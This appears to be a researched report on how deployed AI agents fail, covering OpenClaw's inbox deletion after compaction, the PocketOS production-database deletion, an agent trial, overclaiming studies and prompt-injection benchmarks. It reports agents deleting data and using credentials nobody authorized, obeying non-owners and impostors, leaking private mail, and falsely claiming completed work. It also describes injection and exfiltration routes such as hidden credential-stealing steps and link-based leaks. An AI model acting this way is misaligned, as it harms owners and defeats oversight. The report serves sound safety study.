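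| Limits of autonomy | 1,037 (15.7%) | Acting outside the task 498; taking a consequential step without asking 276; bypassing a security control 88; asking needlessly 81; acting outside its role 52; exceeding its authority when delegating to other agents 42 |
| Social norms | 449 (6.8%) | Overconfidence 237; yielding to the user against the evidence 90; flattery or excessive apology 89; overrating its own work 33 |
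| Exposure of information | 163 (2.5%) | One category |
| Apparent success that misses the aim | 127 (1.9%) | One category |

Five of the six categories under limits of autonomy describe overreach and account for 956 instances, or 14.4 percent. The sixth, asking needlessly, is the opposite fault. Some of the 863 ignored instructions are probably overreach too, since an instruction can forbid an action. Even so, users complained more about agents that kept working without making progress.

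These figures are shares of complaints, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail. People are more likely to post about something dramatic or infuriating, and most of the communities are about programming or running models at home. The language model that sorted the posts was usually right when it flagged a failure, but in a check it found only about two thirds of the failures that human annotators had marked.

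Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories using written scenarios. There was almost no correlation between how often people posted about a category on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03). Yielding to the user against the evidence, for example, made up only 1.4 percent of the Reddit instances, but 15 of the 17 participants who rated it had experienced it. Only 5 of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control.

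That last number may be low because users can't report actions they never discovered. Participants tended to rate the most serious failures, including bypassed security controls and consequential steps taken without asking, as the hardest to notice. Self-reports are therefore a poor guide to how often agents overstep without being noticed, although they do show that it happens outside laboratories.

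Participants most often proposed better instructions as a long-term fix, which made up 36 percent of the remedies. For failures involving the limits of autonomy, they also proposed changing the agent's permissions. Participants who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose instructions and manual checks, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose changing permissions.

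### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting her mail. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she concluded that the agent had lost her instruction in the process.

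Compaction lets an agent continue a session that has become too long for the model to take in. The harness has a model summarise the session so far, then replaces the older text with the summary. Anything the summary leaves out is gone from the context, including any limits the owner set at the start.

This explanation is Yue's own, and she was not certain of it. She had removed every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. Accounts of the damage also differ. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it tried to delete them despite repeated commands to stop. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Ahmed (2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that Yue lost the entire inbox.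 Crawford used the case to criticise companies that avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm.

An experiment modelled on the incident makes Yue's explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox and told it not to act until instructed. Once each session had grown past 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), they compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the restriction was missing from the summary.

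The summary kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 percent). When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. So the lost instruction explains much of the overreach in this experiment, but not all of it. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which is much weaker than current models, and the rates would probably differ for a newer one.

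More capable models lose restrictions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The tasks involved only two programs, and a model that loses a rule doesn't necessarily break it. But in records of real sessions between people and coding agents, compaction also dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

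Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but a rule that the owner typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. After compaction, the context can therefore describe the job well but omit all of its limits. A deletion at that point is still overreach because the owner's authorization has not changed, even though the model no longer has the instruction to wait. As a partial remedy, Wang and colleagues had a separate program extract such restrictions and attach them to the summary, which preserved over 90 percent of them.

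Yue's agent later reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. A rule saved in a file can outlast compaction, but the agent in the next case also had rules in writing.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's production database, which customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company.

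The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. This required a token for Railway's programming interface, which the agent found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request with it, and the database was gone nine seconds later.

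Abdelwahab gives the same central facts in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, though nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's interface carried out the request at once because the token was valid.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, including some limited to one project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. But he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both versions, PocketOS had unknowingly stored a token far more powerful than its purpose required.

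They also differ over the backups. Crane reported that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also held backups at another site. The deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway later recovered all the data. Crane published his statement just over 30 hours after the deletion, while still waiting to hear whether the data could be recovered. News reports such as 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* repeated his claim that three months of bookings were lost. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive stepped in and helped restore the data within an hour.

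The lost data was recovered, but on the Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway has since changed its interface so that users can undo deletions for 48 hours. Legal liability for such losses is a separate question, and Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

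Crane relied heavily on a "confession" that the agent produced when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, including an angry question. The explanation need not match whatever produced the original command.

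If the confession is accurate, though, the incident involved both overreach and an honest mistake. The agent misjudged which environment the volume belonged to. It also overstepped by searching for a credential meant for another purpose and using it for a deletion nobody had requested. If its guess had been right, it would have deleted a staging volume, which would have done far less damage but still been unauthorized.

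The written rules did not prevent this. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. The deletion was a web request, so the rule's wording didn't cover it, although its purpose plainly did. An owner can't list every destructive command, so the agent must apply a rule's purpose to cases its author never considered. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits.

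Reports of deletions have continued. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the claim came from a Reddit post that has since been removed.

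## Agents that obey people other than their owner

An agent can carry out a request exactly as worded and still act without authorization, because the request did not come from its owner. For example, a stranger might email an agent to ask for a list of the owner's recent messages, and the agent might send it. The most detailed record of such behaviour comes from the February 2026 trial by Shapira and colleagues.

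### Six agents and twenty researchers

The trial used six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, a shell and access to a Discord server, where its owner, other agents and the researchers could write to it. Some agents had administrator rights on their machines, and none had limits on which tools it could use.

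During the two weeks, the twenty researchers worked without fixed tasks or scoring. Shapira and colleagues describe sixteen cases. Eleven are their main findings, and the other five are attempts that did not work as expected, mostly because the agents refused.

### Private mail given to non-owners

One researcher, who was not Ash's owner, complained to Ash about lost emails and rejected every solution it offered. He then accused it of breaching privacy, and Ash apologised. Next he said time was running out and asked for a table of all messages since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash gave him the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.

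The researchers invented an owner for Jarvis and planted emails containing a Social Security number (SSN), bank details and medical information. Jarvis had refused to write an email with an SSN in it, so the researchers sent that one themselves. It also refused when a non-owner asked for "the SSN in the email". But when the non-owner asked for the whole email, Jarvis disclosed everything, including the number. Its caution seems to have depended on how the request was worded rather than on what the reply would contain.

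The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of a non-owner's requests, such as listing folders, creating files and transferring data, even when the requests had no clear purpose and did not benefit their owner. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, it treated the request as suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address.

### Damage on a stranger's behalf

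A non-owner emailed Ash, asking it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on Discord that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete her email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash checked with her. Ash then wiped the mail program's setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the email provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the program.

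Ash asked for confirmation before taking a drastic step, as an owner would want, but it asked the woman who had made the request rather than the owner, who would bear the loss. Shapira and colleagues note that it could have told her to change the password instead.

Other requests used the owner's resources. A researcher asked Ash to keep writing the time into a file and to monitor whether the file was out of date. Ash started two scripts with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly predicted waste and processes that would be hard to stop, then offered to build a larger version. In another test, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a single long work session can take, but Flux had also scheduled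 a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Doug and Mira's mail server stopped working after a researcher sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the agents did not warn their owner.

One researcher also used guilt to get concessions from Ash, which had published a post naming him and five others without their consent. When he complained, Ash offered to remove his name, which would have fixed the problem, but he dismissed this and every later offer as insufficient. Ash then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed and agreed to leave the server. It also offered to delete its whole memory file, but withdrew the offer. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it replied whenever someone new wrote to it. After more than an hour, the owner told Ash that the server belonged to it and that it could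 remove anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this kind of pressure works because models are trained to be helpful and to respond to distress.

The company that supplies the model can also prevent an agent from doing what its owner wants. When researchers asked Quinn, which runs on Kimi, about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai and about research on censorship in language models, both answers broke off with "An unknown error occurred". The researchers attribute the interruptions to Kimi's provider, though they would have looked to Quinn's owner like a technical fault.

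### An impostor accepted as the owner

One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash had already turned him down, it noticed that his permanent account number did not match the owner's and refused again. In a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the earlier refusals and accepted the name as proof. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and the impostor was able to give himself administrative access.

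In a later test, another researcher posed as the owner and told Ash to warn everyone it could that a named person was dangerous. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and within minutes members of the lab were asking about it. A third non-owner had influenced Ash for longer through a shared document linked from its memory, a form of prompt injection.

### What the agents refused

Ash refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when a researcher presented this as a test of skill and then as a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter stored email records. It could have done so because it shared storage with the mail server, and a researcher argued that the shared storage must exist for exactly such corrections. However, Jarvis had already disclosed the contents of the same mailbox to him.

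Shapira and colleagues consider some of the refusals fragile. Doug and Mira each received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking the owner's Discord account and accepting the reply "I am still me" as proof. The email had listed that account among the stolen ones, and a thief would have given the same answer. The two agents also treated each other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. This method would also have made them reject a real owner who had been locked out.

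Refusals were also inconsistent. When a researcher asked both agents to move a file, Mira did it and Doug refused, although they had the same model and owner. They later discussed this on Discord, unprompted by the researchers. Doug called the request social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access or information), and Mira said it would stop complying with such requests from that researcher.

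### How the researchers explain the failures

Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no sense of their own limits and lacked a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom they serve, whom else they deal with, who might be affected and what they owe to each. They use a scale of autonomy from zero to five. A level-two agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task, while a level-three agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. In their view, OpenClaw agents take actions suited to level four with the understanding of level two. For example, Ash responded to a small request with two endless scripts, which permanently changed the owner's machine.

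The agents often failed to keep track of who could read what they wrote. One agent, Ash, said it would reply "silently via email only" while posting about a secret in a public Discord channel. Hiding the model's reasoning from users doesn't prevent such leaks, because the leaks occur in the messages and files the agent produces.

These explanations fit the cases, but the trial did not test them. A test could, for example, give an agent a better record of its owner and repeat the same requests. Some cases also have simpler explanations. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, and with one it would probably have deleted one email and left the account alone.

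Shapira and colleagues separate failures that better engineering could fix from those they think are more fundamental. Putting the owner's permanent Discord number in the agent's instructions would partly prevent the impersonation, though other platforms may not offer such a number. Developers can also give agents a private workspace. The researchers expect two problems to remain. A model takes in instructions and ordinary data as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably establish who wrote an instruction. And an agent that doesn't understand who can see its workspace may expose private material even if it has somewhere private to keep it. They admit that the distinction between fixable and fundamental failures is not always clear.

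### The limits of the trial and OpenClaw's reply

The trial shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because the researchers didn't keep a full count of their attempts. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The cases were also unevenly spread, with Ash involved in eight of the sixteen according to the Bau Lab's project website (2026), so the trial can't show whether Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 was safer.

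People caused even some of the behaviour that looked automatic. One owner shut down Flux because it seemed to be stuck in a loop with another agent, but a user had been stepping in every few messages to keep them going. The tests of endless conversations followed this incident. The software was also immature, but many people were already using it. By May 2026, OpenClaw was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

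According to *The Premise*, a page on an unofficial website about OpenClaw, Steinberger and another maintainer, Vignesh, replied that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, not a bot for a group. They also objected that the trial did not compare OpenClaw with similar products, and that the researchers had used a configuration known to be insecure by connecting the agents to Moltbook, a social network for agents.

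The missing comparison matters only if someone claims that OpenClaw is worse than its competitors, and the main failures did not depend on Moltbook. The objection about a single user is more serious. On 22 February 2026, the documentation of OpenClaw (2026) already called sharing one installation among people who don't trust each other "not a recommended setup". Four days later, after the two weeks had ended, OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) opened with a prominent warning on the subject. OpenClaw has since widened its guidance to support group chats among people who trust each other.

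But a personal assistant with one owner still gets email from strangers, and the secret and the overloaded mail server both began with ordinary emails. OpenClaw's own rule is that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority, so an agent that acts on any email shares its authority with anyone who knows the address. To account for this, OpenClaw currently advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated.

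### Measured rates and newer models

Later tests have measured some of what the trial found. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as personal assistants with simulated apps for payments, shopping, travel and work. Another model played a fraudster who could reach the assistant only through messages, for example by posing as a relative with an urgent bill. The attack succeeded if the assistant made an unauthorized transfer or leaked sensitive information. The table gives results for the 160 tasks in Chinese, the only language in which GPT-6 was tested.

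| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Checkable claims the agent verified | Actions claimed but never taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 15.8% | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% | 195 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 14.2% | 212 |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 15.3% | 187 |
| GLM-5 with a safety prompt | 36.9% | 31.8% | 221 |

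Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, the models behind the agents in the February trial, fell for more than a third of the attacks. The researchers designed the tasks with anti-fraud specialists, and in half of them the agent had no honest source to check with, so these rates apply to skilled fraud and not to everyday messages. GPT-5.4 fell for 18.1 percent of the attacks in Chinese but 43.1 percent in English.

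An agent that refused every request would also have a low fraud rate. GPT-5.4 refused 45 percent of legitimate requests from real contacts, and 55 percent with the safety prompt that had made it almost immune to the fraud. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) makes a similar point about earlier privacy tests, which did not penalize excessive refusal and so could not distinguish loyalty from indiscriminate refusal.

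He and colleagues also trained a small model against simulated fraudsters. After training, the share of attacks it fell for dropped from 84.3 to 38.8 percent. It completed 87.5 percent of the legitimate requests and usually checked them first. This suggests that training can reduce at least some of the weakness that Shapira and colleagues attribute to the design of agents.

Agents can also mistake who is asking when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *μ-Bench* (2026), several people share a voice assistant, and the tools rely on the agent to identify who made each request. Depending on the system, agents made unauthorized tool calls in 22 to 72 percent of episodes. Many of those episodes looked successful because the result was right, even though the agent had acted under the wrong person's name or exceeded the speaker's permissions. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies agents that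 use a credential from memory for the wrong user, also with no attacker involved. It found that whether this happens depends partly on how the memory text links the credential to its owner.

More recent models still have trouble judging who has the authority to instruct them. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which focuses on prompt injection, reports an average attack success rate above 60 percent on OpenClaw.

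However, outsiders may cause only a minority of the harm that agents do. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of agent incidents. Among the 72 incidents they studied that had caused real-world harm, they found no attacker in 62. Public reports probably undercount leaks, since an owner may never learn that an agent showed their email to someone else.

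In the same project, Wang and colleagues made the comparison that the February trial lacked. They rebuilt each incident, created a control version that removed only the suspected cause, and ran current models on both. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent in the controls. The project excluded incidents on research prototypes, so these figures don't apply to the cases from the trial.

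### False reports of completion

Ash's claim that the secret was gone could have done more harm than the loss of the mail program. The owner would soon have noticed the missing program, but someone who trusted the claim would have left the password in the mailbox. Many owners know what an agent did only from its closing message, so if that message is wrong, they base later decisions on work that never happened.

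*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents overstate how much work they have done, using twelve models. The researchers asked agents to review sets of files, for example to check the security of a billing service, and to report how much they had covered. All the files fitted within the model's context, and nothing prevented the agent from reading them. The researchers then compared each report with the record of tool calls. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file.

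Agents failed to cover every file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent). In 622 of those runs (80.4 percent), the agent's report was misleading. The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of them and didn't mention the gap in the other 213. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

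How much models have improved on this problem depends on what the test measures. Digital Applied (2026), a software consultancy's site, reports figures from an Anthropic test in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6 percent of the time. Yet in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of 100 runs. The difference may be because a failed test leaves an error message in the context, while a file the agent never opened adds nothing to it.

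Agents that fail a task often report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, on a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents designed to state when they are finished claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures. The share was higher for easier tasks, on which agents claimed completion after very little exploration. An owner who checks only the difficult jobs would therefore miss many of these false reports.

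Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the episodes in which agents acted against their users' wishes. This figure is a share of the problems found, not of all sessions, just as the 17 percent figure for misrepresentation on Reddit is a share of complaints.

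False reports can also make an agent look safer than it is. In the fraud tests by He and colleagues, some agents told the fraudster "I have already called the police" without using any tool. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 claims about actions it had not taken, more than one per conversation on average. A safety prompt reduced successful attacks on GLM-5 but raised its false claims from 187 to 221. For GPT-5.4, the same kind of prompt reduced both.

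A more reliable check is to inspect the system the agent was supposed to change. Wang and colleagues used ordinary code to examine the state of files and databases after each run, because agents misreport their actions. An owner can similarly count the rows in a database or look in the sent-mail folder. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the mail company's website and found that the email containing the secret was still there.

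## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Most non-owners in the February trial wrote to the agents directly. An attacker can also leave instructions in a web page, an email or a code comment and wait for an agent to read them while it works for its owner. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no password and no contact with the owner.

### One stream of text

When an owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, the harness joins the standing instructions, the owner's request and the text of each email into one sequence of tokens, and the model produces its output from all of it. The harness usually marks which parts came from the owner and which from a tool, and developers train models to weight them differently. But the marks are also tokens, and the weighting is a learned tendency that no software enforces. If an email contains a sentence phrased as a request, the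 model may act on it as though the owner had written it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no separate channels for instructions and other text. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model break its provider's rules.

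An agent can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads, because some tasks require following them. A programmer who asks an agent to get a project running expects it to follow the setup notes in the project's README file. Anthropic warns that a GitHub connector can pass malware checks and still load a README containing malicious instructions into the model's context.

An injected instruction can also outlast the session if it gets into a memory file. When agents work in teams, a main agent may have a helper summarize a web page and trust the summary more than it would trust the page. The main agent is then more likely to follow an injected instruction that ends up in the summary.

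Sometimes the user delivers the attack without knowing it. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine task instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included a step to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic's safeguards in the model rely on what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the instruction came from the user. When staff later shared the prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents also read Slack and so could encounter it there.

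### The three conditions for data theft

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and email access alone can provide all three.

The other kinds of access can each meet all three conditions as well.

| Access | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
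|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Files and stored credentials | Downloaded code and its documentation | Any network request |
| Email | The mailbox | Messages from anyone who has the address | Sending or forwarding mail |
| Git | Private repositories | Bug reports, pull requests and code comments by outsiders | Pushing to a public repository or opening a public pull request |
| Browser | Accounts where the owner is logged in | Any web page | Forms, posts and requests for web addresses |

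An agent with all four tools therefore meets each condition through more than one of them, so removing one tool does not make it safe. The table describes typical access, and a git login limited to one private repository with no outside contributors would meet fewer conditions. Willison cites an attack that needed only GitHub's official connector for agents. An attacker could file a public bug report that caused the agent to read private repositories and reveal their contents in a pull request.

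The route by which an agent can leak data is often hard to recognise. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes two examples from 2026. Without approval, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email only to the user's own inbox, but those messages could contain images stored on an outside server. Opening a message sent a request to that server, and the request could carry data. In the other case, Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its chat assistant could open. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the assistant's choice of links spelled out information about the user, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that route.

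Makers of agents usually fix such flaws by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out, according to Willison, but they can't do this for someone who combines tools from several companies.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's conditions into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

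- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should operate only with supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, or with another reliable check.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because "change state" includes deleting files and making payments. This matters for agents with a shell or a browser because an attacker may want to use them to cause damage without stealing anything.

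Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer could apply the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. Each option has a drawback. An assistant that ignores strangers will miss a new customer's enquiry, and one in a test environment can't manage a real inbox. The first option can also fail, because a trusted sender may forward a message containing hidden instructions or lose control of their account.

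The rule applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes change properties partway through. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Anything hostile it read remains in its context, but it can no longer send the internal data out.

An agent with unrestricted shell, email, git and browser access has all three properties, so Meta's rule would not let it run unattended. Many people install such an agent because they want it to work while they are away. Meta acknowledges that some of the most wanted uses, such as background tasks, will be hard to fit into the rule. It also warns that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

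### Measured attack rates

The company Gray Swan runs contests and benchmarks in which people and programs attack AI agents. In one contest, 464 attackers launched more than 272,000 attacks against 13 leading models, trying to take over an agent without its user noticing. The results, published in March 2026, show that no model resisted every attack (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Gray Swan designed the contest with British and American government AI institutes and several of the companies whose models it tests.

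Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the results of earlier ones, the success rate was 5 to 6 percent. Some increase is expected even without adaptation, because 100 independent attempts with a 0.1 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 10 percent of the time. An attacker who can send an agent unlimited email can keep trying, but may not see how the agent responded and so may adapt less well.

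Newer Claude models are better at resisting indirect prompt injection (instructions in outside material that the agent reads). In a Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios.

Anthropic commissioned another comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Claude Code ran in auto mode and Codex in Auto-review, so an automated reviewer checked each agent's actions. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against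 Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models compared. A real attacker could tune an attack on the model the victim uses, which would probably work better. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results in August, which Anthropic notes could change the outcome.

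It is hard to tell from the zero how much auto mode contributed, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09 percent without it and with permission checks turned off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Most of the resistance in this test therefore came from something other than auto mode, probably the models' training. The automated reviewer appears to have mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol, since attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when Codex ran with full access.

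OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 3.77 percent for instructions in outside material, compared with about 0.05 percent for attacks sent directly through chat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 27.0 percent, with 15 attempts per scenario, on a collection of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests.

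| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the rate measures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Single attempts | about 0.05% |
| Attacks in outside material, also by the automated attacker | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with Auto-review | Single attempts | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex with full access | Single attempts | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |

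All five rates are for the same model, so a figure for "resistance to prompt injection" means little without a description of the attacks and the number of attempts. The rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI found that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. The much higher rate that *AutoRedClaw* measured on OpenClaw came from yet another setup.

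GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rate was 8.5 percent on the Gray Swan collection and 0.21 percent on OpenAI's test of attacks in outside material. The second figure is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attackers because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including the two Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

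### What zero in 720 allows

Although all 720 attempts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 percent by the usual statistical standard. This limit assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all 720 fail is then (1 − *p*)^720, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.4 percent.

But the attempts were not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. A model that resists an attack nine times will probably resist the tenth. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 4 percent for the true rate. The right limit probably lies between the two figures, depending on how much the runs of a scenario vary.

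Repeating scenarios also makes the result for GPT-5.6 Sol harder to interpret. Its rate of 5.83 percent is 42 successes in 720 attempts, which could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once or from as few as five that worked almost every time. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the five would have a dependable method.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of attacks may only repeat the same one, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

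Differences between very low attack success rates matter over long periods. If an agent reads one hostile message a day and each has a 0.4 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 77 percent. At 0.01 percent per message, it is under 4 percent. Even if every attempt is independent, 720 failed attacks in a row can't show which of these two rates an agent has.

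Willison argues that in security even 99 percent protection is a failing grade, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent. This argument is strong when an attacker is determined to reach a particular victim, but weaker for criminals who send the same attack to everyone, since a lower success rate means fewer victims and less profit. So the improvement from 5.5 to 2.0 percent is worth having, but it doesn't justify giving an agent access to something its owner can't risk losing.

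The day after Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results, Willison wrote that he would love to believe them but wanted more independent confirmation. He worried about a malicious software package whose setup notes list an extra download as required before the tests can run. This looks like any other setup step, and he could not see how auto mode would catch it.

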